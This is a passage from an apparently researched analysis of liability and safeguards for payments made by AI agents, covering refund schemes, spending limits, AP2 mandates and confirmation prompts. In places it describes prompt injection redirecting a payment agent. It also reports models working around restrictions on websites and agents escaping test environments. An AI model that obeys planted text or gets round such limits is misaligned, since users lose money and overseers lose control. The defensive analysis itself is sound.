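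That is a fair argument against detailed rules, but the association's white paper also gives a reason not to wait too long. It says the 1978 Act's limits on liability gave consumers the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. People may be slow to trust AI agents if they have to pay for every mistake an agent makes.

### Extending the consumer cap

Lawmakers could instead treat an agent's clear mistake like a thief's transfer, so that the homeowner would lose at most $50 of the $4,320 overpayment. Two older works offer some support, though neither is about AI agents. Facciolo would give small account holders, including small businesses, protection modelled on that for credit cards, and Levitin's *Private Disordering* (2011) defends the federal caps at length.

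A cap on the user's losses weakens the incentive to take care but doesn't remove it. The risk is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A protected user might pick the cheapest agent and never look at what it spends. Still, a small share of the loss can be enough to keep people careful. Suppose the provider has installed its check, so one payment in 200 goes wrong, and the user pays $50 each time. Mistakes then cost the user an average of 25 cents per payment. A review that catches nine mistakes in ten saves 22.5 cents per payment, just over the 20 cents it costs. Few users will do this sum, though, and a slower review wouldn't be worth their time.

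Courts may also reintroduce carelessness as a factor. In *Minskoff v. American Express*, a 1996 case that Facciolo discusses, an employee ran up more than $300,000 in fraudulent charges on a company's account over three years. The company's president looked at none of the 28 statements. The Second Circuit held that a cardholder who fails to examine such statements can create apparent authority for later charges, so the $50 cap does not apply to them. A court could apply the same reasoning to a user who ignored an agent's spending for months, though every such dispute would make the cap more expensive to apply.

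The other danger is that banks would block agents, because they would owe refunds for the errors of software they did not choose and can't inspect. Banks have already restricted outside agents even though customers bear most of these losses, so a broad duty to refund could easily lead to more blocking.

Limiting the duty to bank-approved agents wouldn't solve this, since a bank could avoid the duty by approving none. A right to recover from the provider would help more, because it would remove much of the bank's exposure. Bank of America has tied its limit to the question of liability, so a clear rule might even open some accounts to agents, though it wouldn't change a bank's wish to keep cheap deposits.

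### The United Kingdom's refunds for scam victims

The nearest real test of moving such losses to banks is in the United Kingdom. Since October 2024, payment firms there have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, describes the main terms:

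- Firms must refund up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had first proposed £415,000 and cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.
- The firm that received the money bears half, so each firm pays £5,000 of a £10,000 refund.
- The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and eligible charities.
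- The victim's firm may deduct up to £100.
- A firm can refuse a customer who fell short of a standard of caution, for example by disregarding warnings or reporting late.
- The scheme leaves out payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most payments between a customer's own accounts, and disputes about the quality or delivery of goods.

The standard of caution is easy for customers to meet. Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* says that victims are refunded unless they were grossly negligent. Braithwaite (2026), in *Gross negligence in bank payments law*, calls gross negligence a "slippery concept" that is in practice the main limit on a bank's duty to refund payments, and concludes that regulators should rethink it. The scheme therefore still leaves room for arguments about carelessness, but only in extreme cases.

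Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams in the scheme's first year was about 21%, or £73 million a year, below its 2023 level. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and compliance, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Total refunds stayed about the same because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

The evidence that the scheme caused the fall in fraud is good but not conclusive. The scheme applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which fits the theory that liability made them act, although firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. Firms also told the evaluators that the scheme was an important reason they had strengthened their controls. The equal split gave every receiving firm a new reason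 to look for accounts that fraudsters use. In *Studco*, by contrast, the American credit union that held such an account paid nothing.

The refund rate depends on which losses are counted. Firms refunded 65% of all money lost to scams in the first year, up from 54% before. Counting only claims that qualify, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) found that victims got back 88% of their money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics found that the share refunded still ranged from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they recorded scams differently. The regulator planned a consultation on consistency for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

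The results on moral hazard are encouraging but weaker than they look. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that customers became reckless, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But a low rejection rate doesn't show that customers stayed as careful as before, because they can become less careful without becoming grossly negligent. Only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, so most had no reason to change their behaviour.

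The regulator also found no evidence of firms leaving the market. This is weak evidence about whether US banks would block AI agents, because an American bank can refuse an agent and keep the customer, while a British bank can hardly stop offering ordinary transfers.

The scheme covers deception by fraudsters, not an agent's own mistakes. The bakery's tenfold overpayment, its double payment and its payment to a company with a similar name would all fall outside it, because nobody deceived anyone. The planted command in case (d) involves a fraudster, but the definition requires that someone deceived the consumer into authorising a payment, and here the fraudster deceived the consumer's software. A British bank could dispute the claim on that ground, and it is unclear whether the bank would succeed.

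The refunds also work by getting banks to prevent scams, but banks can't prevent honest mistakes in the same way. A bank can learn to recognise accounts that collect money from scams, but the mill's account looks normal when it receives $4,320 too much. Making banks pay for such errors would spread the loss but do little to reduce it, unless banks could see the instruction or pass the cost to providers.

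The British scheme has a similar gap. It places losses on payment firms, but many scams start on social media or by telephone, and the regulator wants technology and telecoms companies to do more. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the scheme. AI agents could make such shifts easier, since they can choose a payment rail by price and may pick one without refunds.

### Charging the agent provider

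The New York enforcement attorney whose remarks PYMNTS reported in November argued most directly that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. The cheapest avoider argument supports this view for honest mistakes. A small minority at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium wanted legislation, but some participants said any new rules should bind the people or companies that build the models.

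Users can already sue providers. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which lists agency law, product liability, negligence and contract among the possible grounds. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, also prevents defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI system they built, changed or deployed, but the user still has to establish a claim.

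These claims are a poor substitute for a refund rule. Few people will sue over $480, and the symposium's participants noted that most online services require arbitration and restrict class actions. A negligence claim also requires proof of a lack of care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. In the earlier example, a provider that installed every sensible check would still misdirect one payment in 200. The user would bear that loss under a negligence rule, while the provider would bear it under strict liability.

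The hardest problem for provider liability is that there may be no provider able to pay. A user can build an agent alone from a freely available model, and a start-up may have less money than its users lose in one afternoon. Providers would also object to covering losses from vague instructions, since almost any purchase can disappoint someone who asked for "nice shoes".

A narrower rule would address much of this. The provider would pay only when a payment clearly differs from the recorded instructions on a point such as the invoice amount or the named payee. People who assemble their own agents would bear their own losses, because they control the software. To protect customers of small providers, the law could require the bank to refund the customer first or the provider to post security. Providers might respond by offering only agents that ask for approval before every payment, which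 would make mistakes rarer but remove much of the reason to use an agent.

### Network rules and insurance

Banks and card networks could also divide the loss by contract. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that the industry consider private rules that bind developers, merchants and banks. One version would certify agents and restrict those without a certificate.

American card networks brought in chip cards without a government order by making merchants and card issuers that did not adopt the technology liable for fraud losses. Cooper and Zywicki call this a "liability shift" in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*. A network for agent payments could follow this precedent by charging the loss from a mistaken payment to whichever company skipped an agreed check.

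However, consumers don't write these rules. The association's white paper concedes that a standard-setting body may reflect its authors' interests and discount consumer protection. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that contracts between businesses don't bind consumers or regulators. To counter the card networks' power, Levitin proposes stronger antitrust enforcement against their limits on how merchants set prices, so that the cost of fraud affects which payment system people choose.

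Supporters can reply that users who dislike one network's rules can choose another. In *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, Gillette and Walt (2008) suggest that parties may prefer a small menu of payment systems, each with its own default rules. Such a menu suits a business that compares terms before it pays a supplier, but it suits the homeowner much less, particularly if the AI agent chooses based only on the fee.

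Insurance would spread the loss without first settling who was at fault. The symposium proposal closest to insurance was for states to license AI providers and require surety bonds. Under such a bond, another company promises to pay customers if the provider doesn't, and can then claim the money back from the provider. But money transmitters can spend $1 million and two years obtaining licences in 49 states, and a similar requirement for AI providers would favour the largest companies.

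An insurer would also struggle to set a price. The average loss on a $480 payment is $4.80 if one payment in 100 goes astray, but 48 cents if one in 1,000 does, and nobody has published the actual rate. A shared fault could bring thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers could start with low limits for each claim and each incident, require test results, and adjust the price as claims came in. That would give someone outside the provider a financial reason to measure how often agents go wrong, which users would need to know even if they bought no insurance.

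### What US officials said in 2026

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency for companies other than banks. At a Reuters event on September 25, reported by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, he rejected new legislation for now and argued for enforcing existing consumer protection law, considering new powers only if that law proved insufficient. He compared AI agents to tools, saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that he gave the same message to businesses that use agents.

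The comparison works well for a shop whose own agent cheats customers, but less well for the homeowner whose tool paid $4,800 when told to pay $480. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is more useful here. Zweifel-Keegan thinks it will in practice require companies to log who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and which limits applied. Such a log would make claims cheaper to settle under any of these proposals. The FTC has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, but it reportedly concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that escaped test environments, with no mention of mistaken payments.

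On September 2, members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the stablecoin company Circle how payments settle and what identity checks are necessary when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Knowing whose agent sent a payment would help trace a loss, but it wouldn't determine who pays for it.

State officials have been more active. Two months after the attorneys general made the appeal to Congress that Pape reported, New York's attorney general set up a unit to protect residents from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). The same office brought the Citibank case, in which it is trying to extend an existing consumer protection statute to online wires without waiting for Congress.

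## Spending limits

Courts and lawmakers may take years to decide who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. In the meantime, a spending limit can reduce the potential losses. How well it works depends mostly on how soon someone notices a problem and whether the agent can get around the limit.

### Kinds of limit

The table shows six kinds of limit that the bakery could set.

| Limit | Example | Mistake it stops | What it lets through |
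|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | No payment above $500 | $4,800 sent instead of $480 | Ten payments of $480 |
| Per period | No more than $1,000 a day | A long run of payments in one day | One wrong payment of $480 |
| Number of payments | One payment to the mill a week | A second $480 for the same invoice | One payment of $4,800 |
| Approved payees | Only the mill's account number | $480 to a stranger or a fraudster | $4,800 to the mill |
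| Purpose | Only bread flour | An unwanted oven | Bread flour at twice the usual price |
| Expiry | Permission ends on Friday | Payments after the job is done | Any mistake before Friday |

No single limit covers all four test cases, so the bakery would have to combine several. The limit on the number of payments stops the duplicate, but it also stops a legitimate payment if the bakery runs out of flour and has to order twice in one week.

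Purpose is the hardest of these to check. A bank sees an amount and an account number but not what the money buys. Someone has to compare the order with a description of the goods, which the seller writes. Where nobody can do this, the closest substitute is a list of payees that sell only the permitted kind of goods.

Expiry dates help because people forget to withdraw access. An agent that pays for a homeowner's new kitchen doesn't need the payment credentials after the builders have left, but a thief who finds them a year later could still use them if they haven't expired.

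### The worst-case loss

The formula below is a simple model worked out for this comparison, and it does not come from a statute or a payment standard. Suppose a limit allows *B* dollars in each calendar period of length *W*. The agent starts making bad payments, and a time *T* passes before someone notices and stops it. If the user is certain to recover an amount *R*, then

loss ≤ *B* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1) − *R*

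where ⌈*T*/*W*⌉ means *T* divided by *W*, rounded up to a whole number.

The formula adds 1 because bad payments can start late in a period. Suppose the limit is $1,000 a day and the owner takes three days to notice the problem. If the first bad payment goes out at 11 p.m. on Monday, the owner stops the agent at 11 p.m. on Thursday. By then the agent can have spent $1,000 on each of the four days, or $4,000 in total.

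A rolling limit avoids the extra period by counting spending over the previous 24 hours instead of the calendar day. An agent that spends $1,000 at 11 p.m. on Monday can't spend again until 11 p.m. on Tuesday. The worst case is then *B* × ⌈*T*/*W*⌉ − *R*, or $3,000.

In a worst-case calculation, *R* should include only money that is sure to come back. An overpayment to the mill doesn't count, because the mill will probably return it but might not.

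A daily limit works well when someone notices a fault within hours, but badly when nobody notices it until the monthly statement. Adding a limit over a longer period fixes this. The table uses calendar periods and assumes that recovery is uncertain.

| Time until someone stops the agent | $1,000 a day | $5,000 per 30 days | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 days | $4,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
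| 30 days | $31,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A user can also set the limit by working backwards from a loss they can afford. If the bakery can afford to lose $2,000 and its owner checks the account every three days, the daily limit should be $500. An owner who checks every day could allow $1,000 and still risk only $2,000. Automatic payment notices shorten *T* further. *Implementation Considerations*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), recommends them even when the agent acts without the user.

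Dakota, a payments company, counts a scheduled payment against the spending limit for the period in which it falls due. This is sensible, but it means that a faulty agent could use up the limits for several future months in one afternoon. Whoever stops the agent also has to cancel its scheduled payments, or the losses will continue.

### Limits that fail to add up

A limit on each payment, however low, doesn't limit the total. An agent stuck in a loop that pays $480 every minute sends $28,800 in an hour without breaking a $500 limit. The account's balance may not stop it either, since Comerica let a thief overdraw an empty account by $5 million. A per-payment limit caps the total loss only when combined with a limit on the number of payments. With at most ten payments a day of up to $500 each, the agent can lose no more than $5,000 a day.

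The same problem arises when a user sets a separate limit for each payment method. Suppose the bakery allows $1,000 a day from its bank account, $1,000 on its card and $1,000 from a stablecoin wallet. The three-day worst case is $12,000, and an agent that can choose its payment method may try the next one if the first is declined. Neither the bank nor the card issuer can see the total. The agent provider may be able to add up the total, or the bakery can pay for everything from one separate account that holds little money and has no overdraft.

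Separate limits for each payee have a similar flaw. In Dakota's system, each new payee would bring a new budget, so a user can add a payee only if they also set an overall ceiling. They can always remove a payee, because that can only reduce what the agent may spend. Zhu and Wang's control applies the idea more broadly. It adds up all the permissions that come from the same source and belong to the same party, so issuing a new permission doesn't reset the count.

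Individual limits also do little to protect an agent provider that has promised to cover its users' losses. If 10,000 users could each lose up to $4,000 and a shared fault affects them all, the provider could owe up to $40 million. It could reduce that amount by limiting how much all its agents together can send to an unfamiliar account in an hour.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) represents spending limits as signed records. Google started the protocol and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes security standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). A FIDO working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa is developing it.

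AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes between two stages, an open mandate that contains the limits the user has approved and a closed mandate that covers one particular purchase. If the bakery's owner wants an agent to order flour from the mill's website while the owner is asleep, the open mandate would contain the owner's limits and the closed mandate would cover that order.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate says which goods the agent may buy and from whom. The payment mandate says how much it may spend and by what means.
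2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code and no AI model, shows both to the owner. The owner approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with the owner's key. The signed records name the agent's own key, so that another agent can't use them.
3. The agent fills a cart on the mill's website, and the mill signs the cart.
4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. A code computed from the cart's contents ties both to that cart.
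5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the owner's limits. If it passes, the wallet releases a token that the mill can charge. The card network may check the payment too.
6. The mill checks the goods against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment. Both return signed receipts.

In one variant, the agent provider signs the open mandates instead of the owner, which makes the record weaker evidence if the two later disagree about what the owner approved.

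AP2 supports all six kinds of limit. Its *Payment Mandate* covers amounts, total budgets, the number and frequency of payments, payees and dates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds limits on merchants and on the exact items in the cart. In the documentation's sample purchase, the user allows one pair of trainers from one merchant for up to $200, and the permission expires an hour after the user signs it. The agent buys them for $199. A mandate that allows one payment a week would also have stopped the bakery's second $480 payment on the same day, unless the agent had another mandate to use.

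A total budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment because someone has to keep a running total. Several parties check each mandate, and AP2's budget rule does not specify which of them keeps that total.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed a limit that is enforced with a running total. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), a company's agent proposes two $4,000 payments at once when only $5,000 of its monthly allowance remains. If the software checks both before it adds either to the total, both pass and the agent spends $8,000. The companion design in *Provable Compliance* (2026) sets the money aside before it issues a one-time permit to pay, so only $1,000 would be left when the second payment was checked. The agent in these examples may spend $25,000 a month, so a fault that spanned the end of a month could still cost two months' allowance, or $50,000.

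The current text is also unclear about the units for spending limits. AP2 expresses payments in cents, so 27999 means $279.99, and the limit on an amount should be in cents too. But the sample limit next to this rule is "100.50", which looks like dollars. The text gives no unit for the budget, and the sample is "1000.00". If one developer writes a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another's software reads the number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. Developers should agree on the unit and test it with a payment just over the limit.

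The protocol is also of limited use to a business that pays invoices by bank transfer. According to AP2's documentation, the initial version supports card payments and similar methods, and support for real-time bank transfers is planned for later.

### Card tokens and blockchain allowances

A card token stands in for a card number and works only under certain conditions. The token in Stripe and OpenAI's shopping protocol is good for only one merchant and one cart total, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. The AI model never handles the customer's card details. If an attacker uses planted text to take over the model, they can't spend that token at another shop or for a larger sum.

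As of April 2026, Visa's public rules required payments by AI agents to use a token issued for that purpose and to pass an identity check. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a payment beyond the consumer's limits fails before it goes to the issuer for approval. Mastercard offers what it calls Agentic Tokens, but its public processing rules did not mention AI agents at that time, so FBT Gibbons had to infer how Mastercard's older rules on stored cards and disputes would apply to them.

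A token for one cart limits the payee and amount of that purchase but not the agent's total spending. An agent that can request a new token for every cart could make any number of purchases, so whoever issues the tokens needs to track the total as well.

On a blockchain, a program called a smart contract can hold the user's money and enforce the spending limit itself. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes such a contract. In one example, an agent may spend up to ten digital dollars a day on cloud services. When the agent requests a payment, the contract adds it to what the agent has already spent that day and releases the money only if the total is within the limit. The contract can check the amount and the receiving address but not whether the recipient sells cloud services, so in practice this purpose limit would need a list of approved addresses.

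Some spending limits are a fixed sum that doesn't renew. ERC-20, the common standard for tokens on Ethereum, lets an owner approve a total that someone else may withdraw. Mao and colleagues describe another version in the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo. The payer puts money in escrow, and the agent pays for a service from it bit by bit with signed vouchers. Even if nobody checks for a month, the loss can't exceed the deposit unless the agent can make further deposits. A fixed sum suits a job with a known budget better than a bakery's regular bills.

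### Why the check must sit outside the model

Writing "never spend more than $1,000 a day" in the agent's instructions is the easiest way to set a limit and also the weakest, because the model has to retain the limit, add up its own spending and comply with it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) lists losing track of a task over longer contexts among the known faults of language models, so a running total in the model's memory is unreliable. Someone can also plant text telling the model that the limit has changed. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

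AP2's *Agent Authorization* argues that even well-behaved agents are unpredictable and so need tighter constraints than human users. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every AI model as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore requires ordinary code to carry out each check, even if an AI model does the rest of the work for the party doing the check. The protocol also suggests keeping the agent's signing key behind such code, so that the model can ask for a signature but the code signs only after verifying the purchase.

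One of AP2's rules falls short of this standard. To stop an agent from using one mandate for two purchases at once, AP2 forbids the part of the agent that runs on a model from signing both, but says only that the wallet, card network or payment processor "may" reject the second. A model under an attacker's control won't obey the ban on signing both, so the wallet should always reject the second purchase.

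A limit outside the model can still fail if the software checks it too early. Suppose a company's procurement agent confirms at 9 a.m. that it may commit $20,000. At 10, the finance director cuts the limit to $10,000. At 11, the agent orders equipment for $18,000 without checking again. The order exceeds the new limit by $8,000, but the company may have to honour it if it had told the supplier about the old limit and not about the cut.

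The software should therefore check the current limit at the moment of payment. Zhu and Wang's control does this each time the agent tries to use a permission. Signed mandates make the problem worse because a mandate for $20,000 still looks valid after the company changes its mind. Acharya's design records cancellations in a public registry that anyone can check before accepting a payment. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task, which at least limits how long an outdated permission can do harm.

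### Wrong purchases within the budget

Spending limits don't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing at a permitted price. If the bakery needs bread flour and the agent buys $480 of cake flour from the mill, the purchase is still within the limits on amount, payee and date. Acharya concedes that an agent could "still act within its allowed scope in undesirable ways". Many of the unsuitable purchases in Visa's study of shopping agents may well have been within budget.

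Small losses can continue for a long time because nothing draws attention to them. Suppose a seller's false claim about stock leads the agent to pay $480 every week for flour that another mill sells for $380. The bakery loses $5,200 in a year without reaching a limit of $500 per payment or $1,000 a day. With a daily limit of $1,000 and a year to notice, the worst-case formula gives $366,000, which is correct as an upper bound but too far above the actual loss to be useful.

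A tighter limit would help more. If the bakery capped each order at $400, the agent could overpay by at most $20 a week. But the agent would stop buying flour once the market price rose above $400, and the owner would have to step in.

Limits on the exact goods can catch the cake flour. Under AP2's rule, every item in the cart must be on the user's list, in the right quantity. In the protocol's example, the user accepts either a red or a blue pair of shoes, plus one pair of socks. A cart with both pairs of shoes or without the socks fails. The rule works for the bakery, which buys the same flour every week, but poorly for someone who asks an agent to find a birthday present, because they don't yet know what to put on the list.

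Spending limits also miss actions that cost nothing. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user allows an agent to take on one other software agent as a helper, but the agent signs up for four free ones under different names. A limit on the number of sign-ups would catch this.

### Lodging the limit with the bank

A limit can affect who pays for a mistake as well as whether the payment goes through. Suppose the bakery's limit is $1,000 a day, but the software that enforces it fails and $4,000 leaves the account in one day.

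If only the agent provider was given the limit, the bakery will normally owe the full $4,000 and have to claim the excess $3,000 from the provider. If the bakery had given the limit to Bank A, Article 4A's rule on customer restrictions normally makes the bank bear the excess $3,000.

| Event | Limit with the provider only | Limit with Bank A |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text takes over the model | Provider's software still blocks the excess | Bank A still blocks the excess |
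| Thief steals the bakery's bank login from the provider | Nothing blocks the thief's orders | Bank A blocks the excess |
| The check fails and $4,000 leaves in a day | Bakery normally owes $4,000 | Bakery normally owes $1,000 |

A signed mandate doesn't have this legal effect by itself. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for what the agent does. AP2 sends the payment mandate to the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. If the user's bank never receives the mandate, it can't restrict which orders the bank may accept.

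Card issuers have the same gap. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what the consumer authorised. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework that would let them register and retrieve this information before, during and after a payment. An issuer that could see a $500 limit before it approved a $4,800 charge would find it harder to argue that the agent appeared to have authority. In the older case of *Martin v. American Express*, however, the cardholder's letter about a $1,000 limit did not protect him.

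The homeowner's transfers fall under Regulation E. A spending limit at the bank will block payments if the bank applies it, but it probably won't shift the loss to the bank unless the bank has promised to cover it.

A business is probably best off setting limits with both the provider and the bank. The provider can add up spending across cards, bank accounts and wallets, which the bank can't do, while the bank's limit still works if someone takes over the provider's systems. The bank's limit can be higher, say $1,500 a day against the provider's $1,000, so that it rarely interrupts ordinary business.

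## Confirmation before payment

A spending limit applies equally to a correct $480 payment and a wrong one, but a person who sees the wrong payment before it goes out may notice the error. Businesses and banks have long used such checks for large payments, and designers of AI agents can use them too. How much they help depends on what the person sees and how often the agent asks for confirmation.

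### Dual control and call-backs

One such check is dual control, which requires a second employee to approve a payment. Choice Escrow turned it down. Another check is the call-back, in which someone telephones to confirm a payment before it goes out. The bank may call its customer, or the customer may call a supplier whose bank details seem to have changed. The caller should use a number already on file, because a fraudster who forges an invoice can also put a false number on it. A call to Olympic Steel would probably have exposed the fraud in *Studco*.

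Both checks work only if the second review is independent of the first. The three approvals at Citibank weren't independent, because they rested on the same misunderstanding. An AI agent can replace the employee who enters the payment, provided the agent can't use the approver's credentials. A call from Bank A adds no protection if the agent answers it.

### Undoing an error made with someone else's software

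Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the state law on electronic contracts, gives shops a reason to offer a confirmation step. An individual can undo an error made while dealing with someone else's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it.

Suppose the homeowner types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's website and the order goes through at once. Under the text published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the homeowner can cancel the order if they promptly tell the shop, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and haven't used or benefited from them. The shop's terms can't remove this right, but it doesn't arise if the shop first shows the homeowner the order and asks them to confirm it.

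The section does little for a user whose own AI agent makes the mistake. If the homeowner's agent orders ten, the official comment treats this as a system error rather than an individual's error, so the ordinary law of mistake applies. If the homeowner mistypes an instruction in the provider's app, the homeowner could argue that the app is someone else's automated system. That argument might undo the instruction to the provider, but it wouldn't undo the purchase from the shop.

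Another part of section 10 does cover errors by software. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo an order containing an error that the other would have caught by following it. According to the comment, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine made the error. The bakery and the mill could agree that the mill will telephone the owner about any order above $1,000. If the mill skips the call and ships $4,800 of flour that the agent ordered by mistake, the bakery can probably undo the purchase. The bakery's payment order to its bank would still fall under Article 4A.

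### Payee-name checks

Before sending a transfer, banks in the UK and the EU now ask the payee's bank whether the payee's name matches the account number. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the possible answers: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account. In *Studco*, by contrast, only the receiving credit union had the warnings.

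The UK's six largest banking groups introduced the check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. Payments to mistyped or wrong account details then fell as a share of all payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021). The share began to fall when the first banks joined and kept falling as others followed, which suggests that the check caused the drop. It levelled off at the end of the year. Pay.UK, which sets the rules for the service, later reported in its own *Confirmation of Payee* that the rate of claims to recover payments sent in error had fallen by 53%.

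The evidence on fraud is weaker. In late 2020, scam payments fell at firms that offered the check and rose at firms that didn't, so some fraudsters probably moved to the firms without it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) found only "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of certain scams. Eftsure's *A name check at payment is the floor, not the finish line* reports that an official at EBA Clearing, which runs European payment systems, has said the EU's version has not significantly reduced fraud.

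Many people pay despite a warning, and they learn to ignore warnings when most are false alarms. British fraudsters told victims that a new "safe" account couldn't produce a match yet, and the regulator also suspected "click fatigue" from too many screens. In France, about 80% of 180 million early checks returned a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*. The other 36 million or so did not, yet the volume of transfers barely changed, so most of those payers presumably went ahead or corrected the name.

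The check catches few kinds of mistakes by an AI agent. It can't catch the $4,800 payment or the duplicate, because the payee is right. It catches the payment to a company with a similar name only if the agent enters the mill's name with that company's account number. It also catches a false invoice that pairs the mill's name with a thief's account number, but not planted text that supplies a name matching the thief's account. An agent might accept a planted explanation for a mismatch, much as scam victims do, so the result of the check should go to the user or to ordinary code that can hold the payment.

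### When to ask

Like the worst-case formula for spending limits, the rule below is a simple model worked out for this comparison. Suppose a payment of *x* dollars has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a person who reviews it catches an error with probability *d*. If a share *r* of a lost payment is recoverable, the review saves *x* × *p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) on average. If asking costs *k* in time and attention, it is worth asking when

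*x* > *k* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*))

Suppose one payment in 100 is wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, half the money is recoverable and asking costs 50 cents. The threshold for asking is then about $167. The agent should ask about the $480 invoice but not about a $40 delivery of yeast.

All four inputs are uncertain. The error rate for real payments is unknown, and studies of how well people catch errors mostly concern other tasks. The mill may return everything and a thief nothing. Fifty cents corresponds to about 33 seconds for someone whose time is worth $54 an hour. The threshold moves a long way when one input changes:

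| Change to the example | Ask above |
|---|---|
| None | $167 |
| One payment in 1,000 is wrong | $1,667 |
| One payment in 20 is wrong | $33 |
| None of the money is recoverable | $83 |
| Asking costs $3 | $1,000 |

The confirmation threshold should therefore vary with the payment. It should be lower for a first payment to a new supplier, which is probably riskier than the fiftieth payment to the mill, and for a stablecoin payment, which is usually harder to recover than a card payment.

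*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when an agent should pause during a long task so that the user spends the least total time checking and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, pauses along the way cut the time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The model assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. A payment can't be reliably undone, so at least one check has to come before the money leaves.

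### How well people catch an agent's errors

The most discouraging figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding tool. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. At these rates, the $167 threshold would rise to $588 early in a session and $2,000 later. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

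Yan (2026) studied a situation closer to payments in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In a group of 34 people who approved or rejected every action, 12 approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. In another group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but people still approved 46% of them. Some may have wanted the insurance, and no real money was at stake, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

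Better confirmation prompts seem to help people catch bad requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attached a file of raw invoice data. People with an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the original instruction and a log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%, and those whose prompt explained the combined effect of those steps approved 24.2%. With only 20 people in each group, the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

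The table puts these results into the formula and leaves the other inputs as they were.

| Study | Bad actions caught | Ask above |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.6% | $735 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | $222 |
| Yan, a prompt for every action | 59.7% | $168 |
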